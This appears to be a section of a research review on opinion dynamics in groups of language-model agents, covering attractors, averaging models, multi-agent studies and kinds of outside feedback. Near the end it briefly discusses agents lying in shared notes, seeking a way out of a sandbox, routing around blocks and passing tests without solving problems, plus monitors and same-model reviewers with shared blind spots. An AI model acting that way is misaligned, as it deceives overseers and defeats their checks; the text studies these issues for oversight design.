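| Process | Repeated runs from one start | Runs from different starts | Without other agents' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wandering | Average stays put, variance grows in proportion to time | Stay apart on average | Continues |
| Pull towards a fixed point | Average moves to that point, variance levels off | End around the same point | Continues |
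| Influence from others | Average moves with the others' opinions | End wherever the others lead | Stops |

Homogenization, a fall in the spread of opinions, can be mistaken for influence between agents. Suppose two managers run on the same model, which has an attractor at +0.8 with k = 0.1. They start at −0.5 and +0.5 and never exchange a message. After 20 steps they are at about +0.64 and +0.76, so the gap between them has fallen from 1 to 0.12. Their final positions are evidence that the attractor caused this rather than mutual persuasion, because equal averaging would have brought them together at 0.

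Fadel and colleagues control for this by pairing each group run with a solo run that starts from the same first replies. They subtract the group's final variance from the solo agents' final variance, so a positive result means that interaction removed some diversity. But this difference can understate influence. If the solo agents all reach the same attractor, interaction has almost no variance left to remove, and the result will be close to zero even if the agents would have adopted any position the others held.

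Influence combined with random wandering can also look like an attractor. Ten managers who average each other's opinions equally will stay close together, but each round's accidental changes still shift the group's average by a random amount with variance σ²/10. With σ = 0.05, the shared opinion typically ends about 0.16 from its starting point after 100 rounds. On a chart, all ten lines would follow the same random walk, which could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of a pull. A single run of a ten-agent town therefore counts as one observation of where such towns end up, not ten.

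Pull and influence can operate together too. Suppose two agents have different attractors, a distance A apart. At each step, each covers a share k of the distance to its own attractor and a share c of the distance to its partner. They settle at a distance of

kA / (k + 2c)

If c equals k, that is a third of A. The agents end up closer together than they would have alone but, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, they still don't agree. The two models make similar predictions from a single starting point, because a fixed attractor and a fixed first opinion both limit how far an agent moves toward the others, and in the same way. To tell the models apart, researchers would have to restart the agents with different first opinions and see whether the resting points change.

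Even when a model matches a chart well, the match is only modest evidence about the cause. Flache and colleagues conclude that the field has many explanations for the same patterns, has tested them very little against data, and still can't reliably predict what will happen in a particular real case. They also warn that tiny changes in a model's assumptions can change its results completely. This problem already exists for models of human groups, and language models add another because nobody wrote down the rule an agent uses to update its opinion.

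### Adding an outside signal

Nothing in these models so far comes from outside the group. Suppose an operator now corrects the fund manager at every step, moving it a share f of the way towards a reference position r. Leaving out the noise, its opinion follows

x(t+1) = x(t) + k[a − x(t)] + f[r − x(t)]

The opinion stops changing when the two pulls cancel out, which happens at

x = (ka + fr) / (k + f)

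Suppose, for illustration, that k = 0.1, a = 0.8, f = 0.3 and r = 0. The resting point is then (0.08 + 0) / 0.4 = 0.2. Although the correction is three times as strong as the pull and never stops, the agent still settles 0.2 away from where the operator wants it. Without correction it would settle at 0.8, so steady correction reduces the offset without removing it. Doubling f to 0.6 reduces the offset only to about 0.11.

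An operator who knew the attractor could remove the offset by correcting towards a point beyond the target. In the example, correcting towards −0.27 instead of 0 would hold the agent at 0. This is one practical reason to find out whether an agent is returning to a trained value or only wandering. If it were only wandering, k would be 0, and any steady correction towards the reference would eventually bring its average position there.

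Corrections during long runs are more likely to be occasional. If the operator applies the same correction only at every tenth step, the agent's position eventually varies between about 0.48 just after a correction and 0.69 just before the next. Even if each correction returned the agent to 0, it would climb to 0.52 before the next one. The equation also assumes that the agent always responds to correction in the same way, but it may not respond so consistently to real feedback, such as a failed test or a reminder.

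Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, studied a more optimistic case. They added a signal of the truth to bounded confidence:

xᵢ(t+1) = αᵢh + (1 − αᵢ) × (average of all opinions within ε of xᵢ(t))

Here h is the truth, and αᵢ is the weight that member i gives to it. Members with αᵢ above 0 are truth seekers, and the rest hear about the truth only through others. If everyone is a truth seeker, the whole group reaches the truth under fairly weak conditions, however small the weights are. Under some conditions, a single truth seeker can lead everyone to the truth.

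No offset remains in this model because members distract each other but have no attractors of their own to pull them permanently away from h. A group of language models with such attractors would be closer to the fund manager at 0.2. The mathematics is the same if h is false, so a mistaken instruction that the operator repeated every day would draw the group in just as reliably.

Most groups would contain some members without access to the signal. Kurz and Rambau proved that all the truth seekers still reach the truth, as long as everyone gives at least some minimum weight to each opinion within reach. The other members may not reach it. For example, one that starts too far from everyone else keeps its initial opinion.

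Truth seekers can also move away from the truth after nearly reaching it. Kurz and Rambau describe a case with one truth seeker and one other member, where the truth is 0.2, ε is 0.2 and the weight on the truth is 0.1. The truth seeker starts at 0.4 and the other member at 0.001, too far apart to influence each other. For 51 rounds the truth seeker approaches the truth, until it is only about 0.001 away. It is then close enough for the other member to influence it, and in the next round it falls to about 0.11. It eventually recovers, but the timing of the setback depends on where the other member started, so an operator could not put a limit on how late it might come.

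Some studies add a source that competes with the truth, and their results are less reassuring and less smooth than the weighted average in the illustration. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) models two stubborn groups competing for ordinary members under bounded confidence. In some cases, a small change in the parameters switches all the ordinary members from one group to the other. *Opinion dynamics of social learning with a conflicting source* reports that, even without a competing source, adding truth seekers barely helps a society reach the truth when access to it is more restricted.

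The fund manager example shows why it matters if an agent ignores corrections far from its current position. With the same numbers and a cutoff distance of 0.5, the agent still settles at 0.2 if the operator starts correcting when it is at 0. If the operator waits until it has reached 0.8, the same correction has no effect and the agent stays there.

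## How well opinion dynamics models describe groups of language models

Opinion dynamics models often predict how quickly a group of language model agents will agree, but they are much worse at predicting what the agents will agree on, mainly because most of these models leave out the position an agent moves towards by itself. Researchers found this by running the same agents in groups and alone, then fitting equations to the results.

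### Ten agents discuss electric cars

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues had ten agents, all running on the same model, discuss electric vehicle subsidies for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent read the others' previous statements, wrote its own, then answered the six-item questionnaire, which gives a score from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour). They repeated this with six models. They fitted the equations only after the discussions, so the equations could have fitted poorly.

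In one version, the agents had committed personas. Five were strongly in favour, such as a climate scientist who considered rapid subsidies a moral necessity, and five were strongly against, such as the head of a taxpayers' union. Two measures record how far they moved from these positions. Displacement is the average distance between an agent's first and last scores:

D = (|x₁(T) − x₁(0)| + … + |xₙ(T) − xₙ(0)|) / n

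Here n is the number of agents and T is the last round. Side retention, S, is the share of agents whose score has the same sign at the end as at the start. An agent that moves from +0.6 to +0.1 adds 0.5 to the sum in D but still counts toward S.

For five of the models, the researchers also ran a solo control, in which the agents answered the questionnaire for 20 rounds without reading or writing any statements. Every agent stayed on the side it started on. The table compares the spread of scores, measured by standard deviation, in these runs and in the discussions.

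| Model | Final spread, alone | Final spread, in discussion | Displacement, alone | Displacement, in discussion | Side retention, in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

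GPT-4.1 and Gemini kept two separate camps, while Opus 5's camps largely dissolved. Opus 5's retention was 0.60, meaning that 60% of its agents kept their original side. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report that only 20% crossed the midpoint. The other 20% presumably ended at exactly 0, which also counts as losing a side. Still, half of the Opus 5 agents moved by more than 0.5 in discussion, and none moved that far alone.

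This is good evidence that the committed agents changed their positions because of the other agents, rather than because they answered questions for 20 rounds. Agents in the control also didn't write arguments, but arguing for a position seems more likely to strengthen it than to make Opus 5's agents move away from it.

GPT-4.1's agents ended further apart in the control, where they didn't talk, than they did after discussion. Supporters of subsidies moved from +0.67 to +0.91 on average in discussion, which without the control could look like evidence that they had talked each other into a more extreme view.

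### A good fit with the wrong cause

In the other main version, the agents had milder personas, such as a rural mechanic who doubted that electric cars were practical or affordable. Their opinions started with a spread of 0.47 and this time moved a long way even without peers.

| Model | Final spread, alone | Final spread, in discussion | Best equation, vehicle subsidies | Best equation, four-day week |
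|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Pull towards the poles | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | Shared attractor | Pull towards the poles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | No clear winner | Friedkin–Johnsen |

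The researchers chose the best equation with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. They most often chose Friedkin and Johnsen's equation, in which agents average each other's opinions but stay attached to their own initial opinions.

For Opus 5, however, the control contradicts the winning equation. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, an agent on its own never changes its opinion, but Opus 5's agents changed theirs so much when alone that the spread of their opinions fell to 0.14, slightly lower than in discussion. Their starting opinions were balanced around 0, so if Opus 5 has an attractor near the middle of the scale, a pull towards it would look almost the same as averaging with the group. The equation could therefore fit the chart well even if averaging didn't bring the opinions together.

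A harder test is to give an equation only the first scores and have it predict all 20 rounds. For the Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol populations, which converged, the error was about a third of the error from assuming that scores never change. For the Sonnet 5 population, which kept the most disagreement, the error was only 11% smaller than under that assumption.

For two models, the best-fitting equation also changed with the topic. When the researchers doubled the size and length of the discussion, a shared attractor fit GPT-4.1 best in three runs and Friedkin–Johnsen fit best in two. The ranking of models by how much disagreement remained was more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two topics. GPT-4.1 kept more disagreement than GPT-5.6 Sol, and an operator could rely on that finding more than on the claim that either model follows a particular equation.

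### Twenty-five agents on one side

Fadel and colleagues studied larger groups of smaller models. In each group, 25 agents discussed abortion, climate policy, immigration or elections for ten rounds. All 25 ran on the same model, a version of Llama, Mistral or Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each agent had an everyday role, such as nurse or shop owner, and an assigned starting opinion, with twelve agents on each side and one neutral. A separate model inferred each agent's stance from its text.

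The agents read either everyone else's replies or those of about six or seven neighbours. Each of the 108 group runs had a matching solo run, in which agents reread only their own last reply.

In 98 of the 108 comparisons, the group ended with less variance than the solo agents. But variance also fell among the solo agents, by 44% on average, from 0.573 to 0.324. In groups it fell to 0.113, so slightly more than half of the groups' drop would have happened without any contact between agents.

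Nearly all of the variance lost in the solo runs disappeared between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance, so dropping that instruction may explain part of the loss. The variance then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 for the next eight rounds, whereas it should have kept changing if rereading their own words gradually changed the agents.

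The groups' stances kept shifting, mostly in one direction. In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still had a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of these all 25 agents ended at the same extreme. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 in solo runs.

When the scoring model disagreed with a human annotator, it usually chose a label one step more extreme, so some of the agents it placed at the end of the scale may have been more moderate. This bias can't easily explain the contrast with the solo runs, because the same model scored those too. The agents' self-declared stances also varied less in 98 of the 108 groups.

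These results matter to anyone who uses several agents as independent checks. If ten AI fund managers running on one model discuss an oil company and then vote unanimously to buy its shares, their operator may learn little more than a single manager's vote would have shown. But Fadel and colleagues used questions with no correct answers, so they did not test whether groups approve more mistakes.

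### Agreement at an extreme is not polarization

The two studies seem to disagree about whether groups stay divided. Committed GPT-4.1 agents kept their camps separate, while one side usually disappeared in Fadel and colleagues' groups. Only 2 of their 108 runs ended with at least seven firm agents on each side. In most groups, the agents became both more extreme and more alike.

Much of the difference may come from the personas. The head of a taxpayers' union has a reason to oppose subsidies in every round, while Fadel and colleagues' nurse had only an "initial belief" and explicit permission to change it. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation, since its final spread in discussion was 0.75 with committed personas and 0.34 with milder ones.

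Group labels also helped keep agents divided. In another condition, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues labeled agents by their starting opinions, told them each group's position and gave more weight to members of their own group. The spread of opinions among GPT-4.1's agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers call outright polarization, while no other model ended more divided than it began. But GPT-4.1's agents had reached 0.60 alone, without any groups, so the labels may only have stopped discussion from bringing their opinions together.

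When all agents started neutral, no division appeared. After 30 rounds, the average spread of opinions was about 0.03, even when agents could choose whom to listen to. GPT-4.1 agents did prefer like-minded peers when they started with some disagreement. In these experiments, discussion could preserve disagreement introduced by the prompts but did not create it.

Cau and colleagues had 100 agents debate for 100 rounds the statement that a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B, half of them strongly in favour and half strongly against, barely changed their views in any network. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B moved towards agreeing with the statement, but more slowly when they mostly met agents who shared their view.

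The researchers then told each agent how its neighbours' opinions were distributed. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions where they had enough contact with the other side. Only ten of Llama's agents agreed with the statement at first, but agreement became the most common view in every network except the fully segregated one. The first experiment therefore showed only that one way of presenting the other side did not change the opinions of Gemma's agents, not that they resist influence in general.

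In the debate, "agree" was always on the same side, so a model that tends to accept any statement would produce the same movement as one with a view about ships. Half of the items in the subsidy questionnaire are worded in the opposite direction to avoid this problem.

### What averaging cannot produce

Plain averaging can't easily explain the movement of lone agents or the 21 groups that ended at an extreme. These groups started balanced, with four of the 25 agents at each end of the scale, so averaging with roughly equal weights would have left them near 0. Averaging could have taken a group to an extreme only if the whole group eventually gave all its weight to the four agents who had started there.

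A more direct test is to measure how one message changes one agent. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, did this in 73,080 exchanges on eight models with at most 9 billion parameters. He read each model's degree of belief in a claim from the probabilities it gave to different numerical answers, so chance in the sampling of a reply played no part. If x is an agent's belief before a message, x′ its belief afterwards and y the belief in the message, the weight it gave its peer is

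w = (x′ − x) / (y − x)

In averaging models, the weight an agent gives its peer's belief ranges from 0, where it ignores the peer, to 1, where it fully adopts the peer's belief. Dhayalkar found updates outside this range, including negative weights, where the agent moved away from its peer. Bounded confidence models also use averaging, so they can't produce such updates either.

A negative weight can mean that the peer repelled the agent, or that the agent ignored the peer and drifted toward its model's attractor. Suppose an agent's belief is 0.5, the attractor is 0.9, and a peer argues for 0.3. If the agent ignores the peer and drifts to 0.55, the weight is 0.05 / (−0.2) = −0.25. Telling the two explanations apart requires measuring the same agent's next answer without the peer's message.

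Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Agents based on four of the eight models became confident that false claims were true, and the network made almost no difference. He attributes this to a small bias, b, that each exchange adds to the average belief. If the average belief started at 0.5, a constant bias of 0.005 would produce complete certainty after 100 exchanges.

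However, the bias may shrink as agents approach an attractor. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) found that most opinion change in two-agent dialogues happened in the first one or two exchanges. This looks more like convergence to an attractor than an error that keeps accumulating.

### The model's own position

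DeGroot's averaging rule had mixed results in one of its clearest tests. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. The rule predicted how many rounds disagreement would take to halve. But its predictions of whether agents would end up for, neutral or against were right 32% of the time, about the same as guessing.

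The groups' final opinions depended largely on the subject. Groups that started mostly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism tended to move in its favour.

A small pull toward the model's preferred position can explain why the rule might predict roughly how fast agents converge but not the position they reach. Suppose averaging alone reduces disagreement by 20% per round, and each agent also moves 5% of the way to that preferred position. Disagreement then halves in about 2.5 rounds instead of 3.1, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. But after 80 rounds, the group's starting average has less than 2% (0.95⁸⁰) of its original influence.

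Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested this idea by adding such a pull to the classical equations. They simulated groups of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted

next opinion = s × own opinion + v × neighbours' average + g × first opinion + k × b

Here b is a position shared by all the agents, and the four weights s, v, g and k add up to 1. Including b reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. Including agents' attachment to their first opinions or giving more weight to like-minded neighbours hardly helped.

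For Qwen3 on gun control, the fitted values were s = 0.68, v = 0.05, g = 0, k = 0.27 and b = +0.64. With these values, a group ends at +0.64 wherever it starts. The weight on the first opinion was at most 0.04 in all nine combinations of model and topic, even though the prompts kept reminding agents of their assigned stance. This is hard to reconcile with the success of Friedkin and Johnsen's equation in the subsidy study. That study's solo runs also suggest that many agents were moving towards a position of their own.

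Some of the apparent pull could be measurement error. Probine and colleagues scored each agent's prompt until the agent had written its first post, then scored its posts. If their method gives a typical post a more favourable score than the prompt behind it, the switch from prompt to post would look like a change of opinion. This is worth checking because the fitted b was positive in all nine combinations.

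Plain averaging should work better on a topic the models have no opinion about. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five agents what kind of person "Noah" was, without telling them anything about him. Over 20 rounds, DeGroot's averaging equation fitted the DeepSeek V3 group almost perfectly, with a total squared error of 0.009, but the error for the Mistral Large group was 1.10.

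This is weaker evidence for averaging than it seems. The agents were prompted to combine others' messages with their own opinions, which is close to being told to average. The equation also had 20 adjustable weights for only 95 predicted scores. Once all five agents agree, any set of weights predicts that they will keep agreeing, so the equation may fit DeepSeek's scores so well only because its agents agreed early. Still, He and colleagues show that averaging can describe a group discussing a topic that gives its agents little reason to prefer any answer.

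### The same start, different directions

If the pull comes from what a model believes, the same population should move differently on different claims. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) tested eight claims on groups of 30 agents with identical starting attitudes. Over 33 rounds without outside campaigns, the average stance fell by 0.15 on the claim that childhood vaccination causes autism and rose by 0.15 on the claim that vaccination has reduced child mortality. The agents still talked to each other, so these runs don't isolate the model's pull, but peer influence alone wouldn't explain why average stances moved toward the evidence.

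The groups lost between 29% and 45% of their variance on every claim, and the loss was unrelated to how far the average moved. Members of a group can therefore become much more alike while their average hardly changes, and an operator who tracks only the average would miss this.

Ignoring the baseline movement can also lead to overestimating outside influence. When two campaigns assigned to opposite sides sent messages about vaccination and autism, about two fifths of the apparent effect would have happened without them. The campaigns also weren't truly opposed, because the agent assigned to argue that vaccination causes autism argued against the claim in 97% of its messages.

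Nasim and Fay then replaced the language models with numerical agents that followed a bounded confidence rule with some attachment to their first opinions. They kept the same network, starting attitudes and message timing. In a discussion about economic growth and carbon emissions, the campaigns' effect on the numerical agents almost disappeared within eight quiet rounds because the agents moved back toward their first opinions, but the effect on the language model agents lasted. First opinions therefore did less to restore the language model agents' attitudes than the rule predicted, even though the researchers had set up these agents to keep taking those opinions into account.

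### Is a stance on subsidies a value?

A score on vehicle subsidies mixes values with beliefs about facts, so a change in the score doesn't show which of them changed. One of the six questionnaire items asks whether subsidies mainly benefit people who would have bought an electric car anyway. A good argument could change an agent's answer to this item, and therefore its score, without changing what the agent cares about. Another item asks whether the market should decide how quickly electric cars replace petrol cars, which is closer to a value.

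The starting opinion was also assigned. When Opus 5's agents gave up their personas, they drifted from their prompts, but they may have moved closer to what the model would have said without a persona. This drift still matters to an operator, because real agents often represent somebody. If a company's negotiating agent adopts the other side's view after 20 friendly messages, that is a problem for the company even if the agent's underlying values were stable.

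The position a model returns to, called its attractor, is a better candidate for a value than the position given in its prompt. Brockers and colleagues provide some evidence that training creates the attractor. They trained versions of Mixtral on messages expressing different opinions about climate change, and each version's attractor shifted towards the opinions in its training data. Because researchers can shift the attractor by changing the training data, it is more than a description of what the agents did.

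Even so, these experiments measured only what agents said. Researchers could test whether agents whose stated opinions shifted more also moved more money by having them divide a budget between car subsidies and, say, buses before and after the discussion.

### From forty rounds to several weeks

Most of these discussions lasted between 10 and 40 rounds. In many, opinions changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so a longer discussion of the same question might produce little further change. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found broadly the same differences between models after 40 rounds as after 20.

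Slow changes could still have gone undetected. In Fadel and colleagues' groups, about two thirds of the total loss of variance happened by the second round, but variance kept falling after that. Some groups that looked diverse in the tenth round might have agreed by the fiftieth.

The larger problem is that history didn't build up over these rounds as it would over days of work. In Fadel and colleagues' basic design, an agent saw only its standing instructions and the texts from the previous round, so its prompt in round 500 would contain no more history than its prompt in round 10. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which ran groups for ten rounds, suggests that agents influence each other only through the current prompt, whereas DeGroot's equation assumes that each agent has a lasting internal opinion. If that is right, the effect of several weeks of operation depends mainly on what the harness saves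 and shows to the agent again, which an equation fitted to a fixed prompt can't predict.

Social platforms provide longer records. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed a year of activity by about 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, including 7 million posts and interactions. It reports that agents tend to connect with similar agents and influence one another, unlike the agents on Moltbook, which showed little sign of adapting. A year is a relevant timescale, but a live platform has no comparable group of agents running alone, so it is hard to tell how much each agent would have changed without the others.

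A stronger test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could give ten agents persistent notes and ordinary work, fit the equations to their first 20 discussions, and predict their opinions a month later. They could also run copies that do the same work without contact, to estimate how much of any prediction error came from the agents' influence on each other and how much from the work and the notes.

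## Which kinds of external feedback keep behaviour stable?

Agents that hear only from copies of themselves tend to end up behaving roughly as their model would have led them to anyway, so an operator who wants different behaviour has to supply outside information. Some kinds of outside feedback work well for narrow purposes. A proof checker keeps false proofs out of a project, and software can stop an agent from sending an email. There is much less evidence that feedback keeps an agent's goals or values stable, and nobody seems to have tested this by varying human feedback over a long run.

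Feedback helps only if something detects the error and then either the agent acts on that information or software acts in its place. The main kinds of feedback differ in what detects the error and what responds to it.

| Feedback | Errors it can catch | How it enters the loop | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated instructions | None directly, though they can restore a rule the agent has lost | The harness adds text to the context, often on a schedule | Nobody |
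| Human correction | Anything a person notices and understands | A message, a rating or an edited prompt | A person |
| Checkable results | Failures that the test covers | A test result or score in the context | A program |
| Enforced rules | Actions that the rule covers | Software blocks the action | A program |
| Judgements by other agents | Anything the reviewing agent notices | A message, a vote or a veto | A model, often the same one |

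A check is independent to the extent that it can be right when the agent is wrong. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, whereas a second copy of the agent is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Reminders

A scheduled reminder can help an agent that has lost track of its instructions. It is not strictly feedback on the agent's behaviour, because the harness sends it whether or not the agent has strayed.

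Dongre and colleagues tested this in their customer task, where each model had a goal such as exchanging a keyboard. In one condition, they restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns. They measured divergence from GPT-4.1 and had another model, o1, rate from 1 to 5 how well each reply fitted the customer's character, goal and situation.

| Model | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Rating, no reminders | Rating, reminders |
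|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

With goal reminders, divergence fell by 6% to 12% and ratings rose by 16% to 27%. The improvement was modest, since the average rating still stayed below 3.5. The experiment didn't test irrelevant messages at the same turns, so part of the effect could come from the interruption rather than the reminder of the goal. The paper also contains a second set of figures, on a different scale, in which Llama 3.1 8B's divergence falls by 31% instead of 7%.

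The results from the rewriting task, where reminders came at the third and sixth of eight turns, are harder to interpret. Dongre and colleagues report that reminders consistently lowered the equilibrium, but their estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. Their estimates fell from 1.8 to 0.6 for GPT-4.1 and from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 was also the reference model, so it was compared with itself.

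The fall for Llama 3.1 8B is also doubtful. In the fitted equation, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + b, where b is the slope of the line. With reminders, b was −2.44, which gives a factor of −1.44. A model that followed this equation would overshoot the equilibrium at every turn, land 44% further from it each time, and never settle.

Reminders work best when a rule is clear and the model can satisfy it immediately. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to keep its text between 100 and 130 words. It wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160, then 125 after a reminder. Similarly, Chen eliminated violations by restoring rules that a summary had dropped.

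By contrast, a reminder would have given no new information to the coding agents that broke rules that conflicted with security, because their rule was in the system prompt at every step. A reminder might have given the rule more weight, but Menon and colleagues found that firmer wording at the start of a run helped some model families much more than others.

### Agents that ignore their scores

An agent can receive accurate feedback after every step and still not use it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2026) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini through simple 100-step balancing tasks, ten times per model. The agents could see their full action history and a separate score for each objective.

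In one task, an agent had to keep two quantities near a target of 100. It could add to either quantity but not subtract, and random changes lowered each by about one unit per step on average. The agent earned one point for every unit it added. When a quantity was more than ten units from its target, the agent lost ten points for each unit of distance.

Both models largely succeeded when they had only one quantity to control. In one run with two quantities, GPT-4o mini kept both near the target for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second at nearly every step, and that quantity finished 227 units too high. In another run, it added increasing amounts until it was adding 325 units in a single step and the quantity was almost 11,000 above target. That step earned 325 points under the scoring rule and lost about 110,000.

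Another task had the agent divide ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided them fairly evenly at first, but from the 11th step it put everything into the first total. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. The reward for adding a units to a total T was

reward = log₁.₀₁(T + a) − log₁.₀₁(T)

so the last ten units earned about 0.9 points, while the neglected total would have returned about 6.3 for the same ten units. The imbalance was also costing 460 points per step by then. A hint in the system prompt about the need for balance improved results, but in one run with the hint GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total from the sixth step to the end.

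Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these runs to illustrate failures. Other runs went well for all 100 steps, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. Both models date from 2024. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can ignore a clear signal, but not how often current agents would.

One explanation they suggest is self-imitation, which resembles the pattern-matching in the trading simulation. Another is that models fall back on maximizing a single number when uncertain. Removing the agent's past actions from the context but keeping its current scores would help distinguish between these explanations. The tasks don't require the history, so an agent that balanced well without it had probably been copying itself.

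In the outside-signal equation, the strength of a correction is a fixed number, f. In this case, the penalties grew enormously while the agent's response stayed close to zero. An operator therefore has to estimate f by measuring how the agent responds, rather than by judging how clear or severe the feedback is.

### Proof checkers

Some checks work without the agent's agreement. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. They had to prove the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and submitted them to a shared repository, where a grader checked them.

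An agent that submits a faulty proof learns that it failed and can try again. The accepted proofs stay correct however the agents behave, so they provide little evidence of whether the agents are changing. If the share of faulty attempts had risen overnight from one in ten to nine in ten, the accepted proofs would have been just as sound, and the work would only have been slower.

A proof checker verifies only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Anthropic supplied the statements and the definitions they use. Without fixed definitions, an agent could have redefined a term and proved something much easier under the same name.

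A correct proof also doesn't show that the agents are working well together. In Anthropic's early attempts at a previous proof of the theorem, agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, although Lean was presumably also checking that work. They improved after moving to a platform that tracked which statements still needed a proof.

Checking a proof does not test the values of the agent that wrote it. An agent could submit correct mathematics and still claim tasks it never intended to do, lie in the shared notes or look for a way out of its sandbox (the isolated environment in which it runs). Anthropic therefore monitored conduct separately, using a classifier that checked every command and file edit before it took effect and another monitor that reviewed the agents' actions afterwards.

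In this run, a very large team stayed on a difficult task for more than a day. It is unclear whether the proof checker kept the agents steady, because there was no comparison team without one and the task gave the agents little reason to pursue anything else. The lead agent also received 19 automatic messages, about one every hour and a half, that gave the time remaining and encouraged it to continue.

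Most work has no equivalent of Lean. A software test covers only part of what a program should do, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has passed tests without solving the problem. Profit is an even weaker check on the fund manager, because a fund can make money for a quarter while its manager ignores the operator's instructions.

### Rules that software enforces

Software can also block an action before it has any effect. The agents proving Fermat's Last Theorem had no internet access, so they couldn't have emailed anyone even if they had come to want to. Akkil and colleagues applied the same principle in their towns, where some tools worked only in certain places.

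Enforcement works only on actions that someone has anticipated and described precisely. The rule "never send more than £10,000 without approval" is easy to enforce, but "don't mislead investors" is not, because the software would have to determine which statements are misleading. A classifier can attempt this but can make mistakes, whereas removing an agent's internet access blocks online actions without having to classify them.

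*BioBlue* shows that a hard limit may do little to keep agents pursuing the goal behind it. The software rejected any attempt to distribute more than ten units in a step, and the agents rarely if ever tried, but they could still add all ten to the wrong total.

On Moltbook, hard limits changed agents' behaviour overnight, while unenforced guidance had little effect. This is good evidence that enforcement changes what agents do, but not that it changes their tendencies. An agent managing a fund may buy coal shares once a block on buying them is lifted. A blocked agent may also look for another route, as OpenAI's long-running model sometimes did. To tell whether an agent's tendencies have changed, an operator would have to record what it attempts as well as what it succeeds in doing.

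### Copies make weak reviewers

Another agent can notice problems that nobody wrote a rule for, and it can read much faster than a person. But if it runs on the same model, it will probably make many of the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 18 of 30 agents on one model independently named a code branch "mvp-game-loop". That was harmless, but the same uniformity makes a bad decision by one copy likely to look reasonable to the others.

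Suppose three reviewers each miss a fifth of an agent's bad actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that the model has a blind spot, so every copy misses the same tenth of bad actions, and each copy also misses one in nine of the rest. Each reviewer still misses a fifth, but the share that all three miss is now

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

or about 10%. Adding a hundred more copies would barely reduce it.

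Reviewers built on other models should help, but they aren't fully independent either. Fadel and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which different models, especially the more accurate ones, gave the same wrong answers far more often than expected by chance.

Whether a copy of the model can detect drift depends on what caused it. If the fund manager buys wind farms because its context has filled with its own arguments for them, a fresh copy that sees only the instructions and the trades may well object. If the model favours wind farms regardless of context, the fresh copy favours them too and may approve. Showing the reviewer the manager's reasoning could also cause the reviewer to drift, since some models that took over a drifted agent's history continued its drift.

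The timing of feedback also matters. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate steering agent to detect and correct goal drift during a run, because a check at the end may come after much wasted effort. It notes that drift emerges gradually from individually plausible actions. For example, a reviewer has little reason to object to a purchase of wind farm shares without seeing that it is one of fifty in a row.

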